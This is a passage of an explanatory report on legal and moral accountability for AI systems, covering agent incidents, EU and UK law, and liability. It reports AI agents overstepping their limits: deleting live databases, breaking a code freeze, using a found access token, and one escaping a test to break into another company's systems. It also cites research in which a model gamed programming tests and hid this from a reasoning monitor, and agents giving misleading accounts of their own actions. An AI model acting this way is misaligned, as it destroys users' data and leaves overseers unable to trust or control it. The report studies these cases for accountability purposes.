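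That explanation had to come from Replit, whose chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation. Within days, Replit began separating development databases from live ones, gave the agent access to the backup documentation, and started work on a mode for discussing plans without changing code. Replit's *Data recovery* now offers separate ways to restore each database, with seven days of history for live data on the Core plan.

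Masad could order these repairs because he ran the company, whereas the agent's apology committed nobody to anything. But Masad's response met only part of Bovens's definition of accountability, because Lemkin could embarrass Replit in public but could not make it open its records. The repairs were also incomplete. On 20 July the agent broke another code freeze, seconds after Lemkin had posted that there was no way to enforce one, and SaaStr doubted that the planning mode would fix this.

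### Why a model's stated reasons can be wrong

A language model writes by repeatedly calculating which word, or part of a word, is likely to come next. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the conversation contained his instructions, the empty results and his complaint. An apology that connected these was a likely continuation. "I panicked" is what an embarrassed programmer might write, so the model's use of the phrase does not show that anything like panic caused the command.

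Training encourages plausible replies because developers reward models for answers that people rate highly. The raters usually can't check whether a model has accurately reported the calculations behind an earlier output. One agent, asked to renumber pages, deleted a law professor's lecture notes and then blamed "my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Carelessness is a human explanation, and it doesn't help the professor prevent another deletion.

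Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's stated reason for an answer can omit the real cause. They gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. Their explanations justified the answer using the content of the question and almost never mentioned the pattern. The researchers knew the pattern had an effect because they had added it, but an ordinary user would have seen only a reasonable argument.

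Those models are very old. Current ones usually write out their reasoning before they act, which ought to be better evidence than an apology produced afterwards. But Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that training can make this evidence unreliable. Their model sometimes took shortcuts on programming tasks, such as making the tests pass without solving the problem, and a second model read its reasoning to catch this. When the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed a plan to cheat, the model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still often cheated. The researchers advise developers against putting strong pressure on what a model writes in its reasoning.

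Written reasoning is still worth keeping because it can reveal a shortcut that nobody would otherwise notice. But it is unsafe to conclude that a model took no shortcut just because none appears in its reasoning.

A deployer can also change a model's stated reasons. *Follow the Norm* (Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of each of three fairly small models. One version learned rules of thumb about fairness and cheating, drawn from a dataset based partly on Reddit discussions, and the other learned the same rules reversed. The study then gave the models 100 dilemmas. In one type, a personal assistant discovers that its user is hiding an addiction or a financial secret from a partner, and must reveal or conceal the secret.

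Models trained on the reversed rules tended to justify their choices by self-interest, such as protecting a reputation, whereas the original models had appealed to safety. Some used respectable phrases such as "setting boundaries" to justify keeping quiet. A system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to a model, could bring out or suppress these justifications. An investigator who reads only the justification therefore can't tell whether it came from the maker's training or the deployer's prompt.

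Nguyen and colleagues still want organisations to log these justifications. They treat the model as a "proxy actor" in an audit, and argue that forums judge people by the explanations they offer rather than by their hidden thoughts. Courts do this, but they can also cross-examine witnesses and punish perjury. Like a face match, a model's explanation can give an investigator a lead but needs independent evidence to support it.

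### Nine seconds at PocketOS

In April 2026, two companies disagreed publicly about who was at fault when an agent deleted data belonging to PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS stored its data with the hosting company Railway.

Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* describes how an agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when a login failed. The agent searched for another way in and found a Railway access token, a kind of password for software, in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave permission to delete storage. The agent used it to delete the volume that held the live database and its backups, which took nine seconds. Rental firms had customers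 arriving the next morning and no record of their bookings.

When asked why it had made the deletion, the agent replied that it had guessed only the staging copy would be affected, had not read Railway's documentation and had broken its safety rules. Crane presents this as the agent testifying against itself. But the rule the agent quoted banned destructive git commands, which change a program's version history, and the agent had sent its request to a hosting company. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, although a sensible programmer would have inferred that it applied to other destructive actions too.

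Crane blamed Cursor for guardrails that failed and Railway for deleting live data without asking for confirmation. Abdelwahab gave Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the agent had used an older route that deleted data immediately, with a token that gave it the widest possible access.

They also disagreed about whether Railway offered tokens with narrower permissions. Crane wrote that it did not, while Abdelwahab listed several kinds and said the right one had existed. He conceded that Railway's process had not made it obvious which to choose. Railway extended the 48-hour delay to the older route, and it recovered the data after Crane had restored a three-month-old backup.

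Both had a point, because PocketOS left a powerful token where an agent could find it, and Railway made that mistake both easy to make and very damaging. In its confession, the agent mentioned neither the token's excessive permissions nor the missing confirmation step. Those are the facts that would help another customer, and the people who had set up or designed the systems supplied them.

Amazon faced a similar argument earlier that year. GeekWire describes a Financial Times report, based on four people familiar with the matter, that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a cloud service in December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Amazon blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool. It said the problem affected only a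 tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions.

The two accounts are compatible. The wrong permissions explain how Kiro could delete the environment, and Kiro's output explains why it did. Amazon had a commercial reason to stress the permissions, because it sells Kiro to other companies. But Amazon both made and deployed Kiro, so blaming the user still left responsibility within the company. Amazon later required a second person to review access to live systems, which would be a sensible precaution under either account.

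### Tracing behaviour to a stage of training

If a model's account of itself is unreliable, investigators can look for the causes of its behaviour in its training. Developers usually build a model in stages. They train it first on a large, general collection of data, then fine-tune it on narrower data, and often adjust it again to make it safer or more useful. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, ask how a model's behaviour would have differed if one of these stages had never changed its weights. If B is a measure of behaviour, such as how often a model wrongly labels a comment as toxic, then

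effect of a stage = B(finished model) − B(model without that stage's updates)

Retraining the model without the stage would give the answer, but often takes too much compute. Subtracting the stage's changes from the final weights doesn't work either, because every later stage started from weights that already included them.

Subtracting the change a training stage made to a model's weights does not always undo that stage's effect, because later stages start from the changed weights. For example, a model has a single weight that starts at 0, and each stage moves it halfway towards a target. The first stage has a target of 10, so the weight moves to 5. The second has a target of 4, so the weight moves to 4.5. Subtracting the first stage's change of 5 would leave −0.5, but without the first stage, the second would have moved the weight from 0 to 2. The first stage's effect on the final weight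 is therefore 4.5 − 2 = 2.5, half the amount subtracted.

Zhang and colleagues estimate such effects without retraining, accounting for the data and details of the training process, such as the step size at each update. They used the method to find and remove misleading patterns that image classifiers and toxicity detectors had learned over several stages. The method is useful to makers trying to repair a model, and perhaps to courts trying to establish where a fault began.

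But knowing which stage had an effect doesn't tell us who should answer for it, because one company may carry out every stage, or several may contribute to one. A large effect also doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong, because a stage is supposed to change the model. The effects don't divide neatly into shares of blame either. In the example, the second stage's effect is 4.5 − 5 = −0.5, so the two effects add up to 2, although the weight finished at 4.5. The method also could not have found the main fault at Replit, because the shared database was not part of the model.

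Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, connects the layers of a system to the people who made choices about them. Someone chose what the model should optimise, someone selected its training data, and others decided where to deploy it, what to ask it and how to respond to harm. Hilbert would grade each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the result. Applied to the Replit deletion, the scheme looks roughly like this:

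| Layer | Who made the choices |
|---|---|
| Objective and training | Anthropic, which made the Claude models |
| Deployment | Replit, which gave the agent access to the live database |
| Use | Lemkin, who requested the app and declared the freeze |
| Response after release | Replit, which separated the databases |

On these facts, Replit should answer for most of the harm, though "intention" is an awkward word for its failure. Hilbert's use of the term includes decisions to leave out safeguards, but a company can also expose live data because nobody thought about the risk. Negligence law covers such oversights without requiring an intention. Hilbert also accepts that the law still needs better ways to divide responsibility when many people build one system.

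### Refusing to let the machine take the blame

A company might still argue that the agent acted independently and that no human should pay. Air Canada came close to making this argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in 2024. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling. According to another page on the site, passengers could not apply after the trip, and the airline refused the refund.

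Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

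Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may have followed a script instead of using a large language model. The case therefore can't show how courts treat deep learning, but it does show that a tribunal can decide who is responsible for a wrong output without learning how the software produced it.

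Similarly, California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), US Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson has also refused to treat agents as independent actors. Brinsa adds that calling an agent "rogue" does not explain how it got the power to cause harm.

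AB 316 stops defendants from using an AI agent's independence as a defence, but claimants still have to prove the rest of their case. Defendants can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it or that somebody else was more at fault. If a car rental firm sued in California over the PocketOS deletion, each company involved could therefore blame the others. Part of Matthias's argument for a responsibility gap also still applies, because defendants can argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

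### Answering for thousands of actions

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the principal, the person on whose behalf an AI agent acts, should answer for the agent. Before the agent starts, the principal sets an agenda of rules, values and conditions under which the agent must stop and ask. Afterwards, the principal inspects what happened and improves the agenda.

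If harm occurs, the principal owes others an explanation even without being at fault, because the principal had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. This duty has been called strict moral answerability. It is almost the reverse of strict liability, which requires payment but no explanation.

One objection is that no one can answer for everything an agent does. Baum and colleagues imagine a researcher whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. At 40 an hour, it would handle 960 a day, and the researcher would need eight hours to spend 30 seconds on each. Hilbert describes a much faster agent, a cybersecurity agent that escaped from a test of its abilities and broke into another company's systems. Its campaign included about 17,600 recorded actions over four and a half days, an average of one every 22 seconds, day and night, which is too many for one person to supervise individually.

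Baum and colleagues accept that continuous review would defeat the purpose of using an agent, but they think looking only at overall patterns is too crude because the harm may become visible too late. In their view, the principal mainly answers for the agenda, which determines when a person must step in during the work. A rule such as "ask before deleting anything" is one decision that covers thousands of possible actions, and a person can reasonably explain why they did or did not set it.

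This is a good reply as long as the principal can enforce the agenda. Baum and colleagues distinguish failures to specify the right rules, to translate them for the system, to make the system comply and to inspect the results. PocketOS failed to specify the right rules, at least if its main safety rule covered only git commands. Lemkin had specified the rule clearly, but the agent did not comply. He could have written a twelfth warning, but only Replit could remove the agent's access to the live database.

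Making Lemkin answer for the deletion simply because the agent worked for him would impose the kind of unachievable duty that Porter and colleagues warn about. He might fairly have to explain why he put real records into an experimental app. Replit was better placed to prevent the loss, and it could have done so without monitoring the agent's actions. Once it had separated the databases, the same mistaken command would have deleted test data instead of real records.

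## European Union law on explanation, oversight and compensation

Replit separated its databases only after a customer had lost data, and it decided how much to tell him. European Union law leaves companies less choice. It gives people a right to information about automated decisions that affect them, requires the makers and deployers of risky AI systems to provide for supervision, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by defective products. These duties come from different laws and often fall on different companies, so someone harmed by a system with a deep learning component may be able to enforce one but not the others.

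### A credit score that counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if a contract requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The person can then have a human review the decision, give their view and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

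A company might avoid these duties by sharing the decision with another company. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts, dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

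If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, nobody had to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application in almost all cases. The CJEU therefore held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA must then provide the explanation, and it needs one of the GDPR's exceptions to score people in this way.

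Under the ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how much weight lenders give it. The consequences of the same pneumonia model likewise differed between two hospitals with different rules. Involving a loan officer doesn't free the credit agency from its duties if the officer almost always follows the score.

### What an adequate explanation contains

In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a customer, CK, a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that showed very good credit standing.

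In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligations, although it had sent her nothing new. CK sued again, and the next court asked an expert what the company should disclose. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. It also included scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account.

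The CJEU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough. She had to be able to understand which of her data the agency had used, and the complexity of the process did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The agency also had to explain why the result behind the refusal differed from the one it had sent her.

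The judges suggested that it might be enough to tell someone how far different data would have changed the result. LIME can help a bank do this for Steve, whose loan it refused, but the bank could choose which change to mention. Suppose he needs a score of 600 and has 550. Each extra 1,000 euros of income adds 5 points, and an unpaid bill on his record takes away 60. The bank could truthfully tell him that he needs to earn 10,000 euros more. But if the bill is an error, removing it would immediately raise his score to 610. The bank must therefore also tell him that it used the bill, or he can't exercise his right to contest the decision.

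It is less clear whether a post-hoc explanation describes the principles "actually applied". LIME only approximates the model, but the bank can test the explanation it gives Steve by changing his income and rerunning the model. A court might accept an explanation that passes this test. It should be much more sceptical of a plausible but untested one, such as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked. Neither judgment mentions deep learning, so courts still have to decide how the standard applies to it.

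A company cannot refuse to answer merely by claiming that its method is a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the scores the expert wanted CK to see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that EU law does not allow such a general exclusion.

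This is a sensible compromise, because an official can check a formula without showing it to the company's competitors. But it is slow, as the CJEU answered more than five years after the Austrian court first ruled in CK's favour, and few people would pursue a dispute over a phone contract for that long.

### Records and supervisors under the AI Act

Explaining one refusal does little to prevent the next mistake, so the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts duties on makers and deployers of "high-risk" systems before anyone complains. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as credit scoring, recruitment and police work. Other systems are high-risk because they are safety components or products covered by the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

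Article 12 requires a high-risk system to record events automatically while it runs. These logs should help people identify risks and monitor the system. The rules are more specific for remote biometric identification, which includes police searches that compare a face from a video with a database. The log must record at least when the search took place, which database it used, the input that led to a match and who verified the result.

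Those records would have helped to reconstruct the search that led Detroit police to Robert Williams, but they might not have revealed its main weakness, which was that one of the two algorithms had left him off its list of candidates. Article 12 does not expressly require the log to include that list, so a forum could have found the omission in the log only if the system's designers had anticipated the need to record the list.

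Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that people can supervise it effectively, with measures that suit its risks and degree of autonomy. Supervisors must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

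For remote biometric identification, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for the police where it would be disproportionate. Article 26 also forbids police to base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on such a search, which is similar to Detroit's requirement for independent evidence. This rule protects people better than the two-person check, because both checkers can be fooled by the same lookalike.

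Article 26 also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must monitor the system, suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

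These rules are close to the criteria that Porter and colleagues propose for assigning roles. A bank that makes an employee responsible for checking scores but forbids them to overturn any would not meet the requirement on authority. But the Act gives no figure for how much time a supervisor needs per case, so a bank could give its employee all the necessary powers but far too many files to review.

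### The dates that now apply

Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect six days earlier and postponed them.

| Type of system | When the duties on logs and oversight apply |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as credit scoring and police face searches | 2 December 2027 |
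| High-risk medical devices and similar products in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
| Such older systems, if intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Cars | Not directly, because vehicle law covers them |

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the delay. If a scoring system was first sold in November 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, a private bank could keep using it without ever meeting the high-risk duties. The maker could also keep selling new copies. This gives makers a reason to release products just before the deadline. The exemption may also cause disputes over deep learning models, because it isn't obvious whether retraining a model on new data significantly changes its design.

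The EU postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time.

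The missing standards are a good reason to delay duties that require engineers to build to a specification. They are a weaker reason to delay Article 26, because a bank doesn't need a technical standard to give a competent employee the power to overturn a score.

The Omnibus also weakened a more general duty that already applied. Makers and deployers previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. They now must support the development of that knowledge but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26 will still require competent supervisors for high-risk systems when it takes effect.

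The AI Act also needs national supervisors to enforce it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a limited number of member states had told the European Commission which authority would be their main point of contact, although the deadline for naming supervisors was August 2025. Until a country appoints its supervisors, companies there have duties under the Act but no national authority to answer to.

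### An explanation when a human made the decision

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply when an employee genuinely weighs a model's output against other evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act is meant to fill this gap. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of system listed in Annex III, if the decision significantly affects someone in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

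The explanation Article 86 requires is much closer to what a forum needs than a heat map is. An employer would have to tell a rejected applicant whether the model had ranked everyone or merely checked for missing documents, and what else had counted in the decision. It would not have to explain how the network calculated the ranking. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it supplements the GDPR.

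The right to an explanation in Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the duties that the European Union postponed. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also seems to cover Article 86. A deployer that receives a request now can therefore argue that the right has no practical effect yet, and a court may have to decide whether that is correct.

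### Whether oversight rules make bad systems respectable

Ben Green, who studies technology policy at the University of Michigan, thinks that rules on human oversight can do harm. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies, including the GDPR, and finds that they call for oversight that most people can't provide. Such policies can also make a flawed system look legitimate, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the employee who checks the output. If the system harms someone, that employee is likely to be blamed instead of the officials who chose the system or the company that sold it.

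The experiments with doctors support Green's doubts about people's abilities, and the AI Act does not resolve them. A supervisor who knows about automation bias may still be affected by it. For most Annex III uses, the maker assesses its own compliance. Public bodies and banks that use certain high-risk systems must assess the effects on people's rights and describe their oversight arrangements, but the Act does not expressly require them to test whether those arrangements catch errors.

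Besides oversight, the AI Act requires makers to manage risks, check their data and achieve a suitable level of accuracy, so a supervisor should not be the only protection against a bad model. However, the Omnibus has postponed those duties too.

Human reviewers also handle complaints, which is easier than watching all day for rare errors in a stream of outputs, because the affected person brings new evidence and points to the problem. CK, for example, was refused on the basis of poor credit although her score showed very good credit standing. Once she complained, any employee with the power to investigate could have seen that something was wrong. Green's evidence about routine supervision is therefore a weak argument against the GDPR's right to human review.

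Green proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all and provide evidence that its form of oversight works, and that the public should be able to review this before the agency goes ahead. Green does not want to remove people from decisions. The Swedish breast screening trial shows that researchers can test a whole workflow, including its human readers. Critics could object that such tests are expensive and would delay useful systems, but a much smaller study would often be enough. Green is right that a government should have evidence that oversight works before it relies on a supervisor to protect people.

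### Compensation without an explanation

The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages. They can instead rely on product liability, which, as in the Tesla case, does not require proof that the manufacturer was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product under the EU's 1985 rules. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, counts software as a product, whether it comes inside a car or over the internet. It exempts free and open-source software developed outside a commercial activity.

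According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the new rules cover only products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the old rules. People can claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. A manufacturer stays liable for defects caused by software updates under its control, or by a failure to supply updates needed for safety. The maker of Matthias's self-adjusting lift therefore could not escape liability merely because the lift had changed its settings after leaving the factory.

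A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. As Chambers' *Defective by Design* points out, this has been difficult because manufacturers usually know far more about their products than the people injured by them. The directive makes proving this easier in two main ways.

A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer fails to comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. Failure to keep a log required by law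 could count as a breach of such a requirement, so the duty to keep records can help claimants.

The directive also helps claimants when a case remains too complex even after disclosure. If proving the defect or its causal link to the harm would be excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that it is likely. The court then presumes the defect or link, and the manufacturer can try to disprove it. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and states that claimants need not explain an AI system's characteristics to qualify.

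Manufacturers can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could restore part of the responsibility gap, because a manufacturer might raise it for an unforeseeable error in a neural network. The defence should fail if the manufacturer knew that errors of that general kind would occur, but courts have yet to decide how specific that knowledge must be. Member states can exclude the defence in some circumstances.

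### A refused loan and an injured pedestrian

Suppose a credit agency in Vienna gives Steve a low score and his bank refuses him a loan because of it. Under the two CJEU rulings, the agency must tell him which data it used and explain in plain terms how they led to the score. He can correct a false entry and ask for a human review. If the agency uses a new system after December 2027, the AI Act's duties on logs and supervision will also apply.

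Steve has no claim under the Product Liability Directive, because the loss of a loan is purely financial. He might get compensation under the GDPR, but only if he showed that the agency or the bank had broken that law and harmed him by doing so. If the data were right and the companies followed the rules, a good explanation may only confirm that he was a poor risk.

Suppose a new car in Lyon fails to detect a pedestrian, Maria, and breaks her leg. The GDPR's right to an explanation probably won't help her, because it concerns decisions a company makes about a person by processing their data, and a failure to brake hardly fits that description. Article 86 doesn't cover cars. But she can claim compensation from the manufacturer without showing that anyone there was careless.

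Maria could use a police report and a witness to make her claim plausible, then ask for the car's sensor records and the manufacturer's test results. Her experts might never find out why the neural network failed to detect her, but they could drive the same model of car towards a moving dummy, as Thatcham Research did after the Tempe crash. If the car repeatedly failed to brake, that would be good evidence of a defect, even without an explanation.

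The manufacturer could reply that Maria had stepped out too late for the car to stop. A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) and braking at 7 m/s² needs about 14 metres to stop, ignoring any delay before braking. If she stepped out 8 metres ahead, a perfect system would still have hit her at about 32 km/h, since √(13.9² − 2 × 7 × 8) is 9 m/s. The two sides would then dispute how much worse the defect had made her injuries, which they could do without explaining the model.

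The driver's carelessness would not reduce what the manufacturer owes Maria, although the manufacturer might recover some of the money from the driver under national law. Under this rule, Tesla would have owed the Key Largo victims all of their compensation instead of a third. But the directive does not provide for punitive damages, so Tesla would still have owed less in total.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

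Product liability mostly applies to manufacturers and importers. Someone harmed by a hospital's careless use of a non-defective product usually has to sue under national law and prove fault. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Under a draft from the Council of the EU, the directive would cover the disclosure of information and the burden of proof in fault-based claims over AI.

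Suppose a hospital feeds its pneumonia model images from a type of scanner that the model's instructions exclude, and the model marks a sick patient's scan as clear. The patient may be able to prove that the hospital ignored the instructions and that the missed diagnosis harmed her. Proving that the scanner caused the error is much harder, because the model might have missed the disease anyway. Under the proposal, a court could have presumed this causal link if it was reasonably likely. The hospital could have rebutted the presumption, for example by showing that the model made the same mistake on an image from an approved scanner.

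The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the AI Act and the new product liability rules already covered many of the same issues, and that companies should not face more rules before anyone knew how the existing ones worked. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, accused the Commission of choosing legal uncertainty that would benefit big technology companies.

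The argument for waiting to see how the AI Act worked was reasonable when the Act's main duties were due in 2026. It is weaker now that the EU has postponed them by at least 16 months for Annex III uses and a year for medical devices. The proposal was also fairly modest, because claimants would still have had to prove fault. But national courts already have ways to help claimants. German law, for example, presumes that a gross medical error caused the patient's injury if it could cause an injury of that kind. Whether the patient in the scanner example gets similar help now depends on the country where she was treated.

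## A British law that names in advance who answers for a self-driving car

Someone harmed by an AI system in the EU may have to work out which of several companies owed them a duty before they can enforce it. Britain has tried to settle this in advance for self-driving cars. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a car can legally drive itself only after the government has authorised it and recorded in a public register who answers for how it drives. Many of the detailed rules are unfinished, but the Act shows where responsibility would fall.

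### Who answers for what

To be authorised, a car must be able to travel autonomously, safely and legally in the places and conditions named in its authorisation. A car travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching the road in order to step in. A car that relies on someone to watch the road, as Uber's did in Tempe, fails this test however well it drives.

The company in the register is the authorised self-driving entity, probably the carmaker or the software developer. It must make sure the car continues to pass the test. It must also be competent, of good repute and in good financial standing. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), it needs enough money to update the software throughout the car's life and pay any penalties.

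Some cars will need a person who can take over. While the car drives itself, this person is the user-in-charge, and the Act gives them immunity from prosecution for the way it drives. They must still be awake, sober, licensed and in the driving seat. They may watch a film on the car's built-in screen, but they can't use a phone. They also remain responsible for unpaid tolls. They lose their immunity if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself where it isn't authorised to.

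The car can issue a transition demand, which gives the user-in-charge a set period to take over. The car must drive safely during that period, alert the user again at the end of it, and stay safe if the user does nothing.

Other cars will have no user-in-charge. A licensed operator must oversee their journeys, detecting and responding to problems. One company can be both the operator and the self-driving entity.

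### One journey, three ways

Suppose Nadia is in a car that drives through a red light near Leeds and injures a cyclist. In the first version, the car is driving itself and has given no warning. In the second, it has asked Nadia to take over and she has ignored the request. In the third, the car is a driverless taxi and Nadia is a passenger.

| | Driving itself | Nadia ignores the demand | Driverless taxi |
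|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal | Nadia is immune | Nadia may be liable once her time runs out | Nadia is not the driver |
| Regulatory | Self-driving entity | Self-driving entity, if the car broke the rules | Self-driving entity, operator or both |
| Who first pays the cyclist | Car's insurer | Car's insurer | Taxi's insurer |
| Key evidence | The traffic light and whether the system was on | When the demand began and ended, and what the car did next | The car's records and the operator's |

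If the car makes a mistake while driving itself, the regulator can fine the company, order it to prevent similar mistakes, make it compensate road users or suspend the car's authorisation, but the Act does not make the company guilty of a driving offence in Nadia's place. The regulator needs to show only that the car did something that would be an offence if a person had been driving. It must assume that nothing can be proved about that imaginary driver's state of mind, so nobody has to explain the neural network to establish the breach.

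The regulator can still ask how and why the car ran the light, and the company may have to investigate the network to fix the problem. An explanation could also matter to the insurer. Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the cyclist if the car caused the crash while driving itself, then tries to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the insurer sues the manufacturer over a defect, it takes on the technical dispute the cyclist would otherwise have faced.

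Nadia has to prove that the system was driving, and the company may hold the records she needs. She keeps her immunity if the car hands back control too late for a careful and competent driver to avoid the offence. This rule would matter in a case like the one at Key Largo, where Autopilot shut off just before the collision.

If Nadia ignores the car's demand to take over, she is immune until the transition period ends. After that she can be prosecuted for how the car is driven, even if she never touches the wheel. But the car is required to deal safely with her failure to respond, perhaps by stopping. If it broke that requirement by driving through the red light, she keeps her immunity. She has to produce enough evidence to raise this point, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

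The records also affect whether Nadia can claim for her own injuries. If the system was driving, she can claim from the insurer, although her carelessness might reduce the payment. If it had switched off and she caused the crash, a conventional policy would usually cover the cyclist's injuries but not hers. Both questions depend mainly on when the car issued its demand and when the system switched off, which a simple log can record.

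In a driverless taxi, Nadia could be asleep or drunk without committing a driving offence. The self-driving entity answers to the regulator if the taxi runs the red light, unless the operator caused this entirely by breaching its licensing rules. If the software misread the light and the operator also missed a fault, the regulator could therefore penalise both the entity and the operator. An operator that hires another firm to monitor its cars would still be legally responsible for overseeing them.

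Companies can't avoid these duties by sending out a car with neither a driver nor a licensed operator, because doing so is itself a crime. If the car kills someone, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

### What applies in London now

The government can't authorise any self-driving car until Parliament approves a statement of safety principles. The Department for Transport's draft, published in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes that self-driving cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard is higher than that of the average driver, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). TransportXtra's *Self-driving technology framework consultation launched* reports that the government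 wants the full regulations in place from the second half of 2027.

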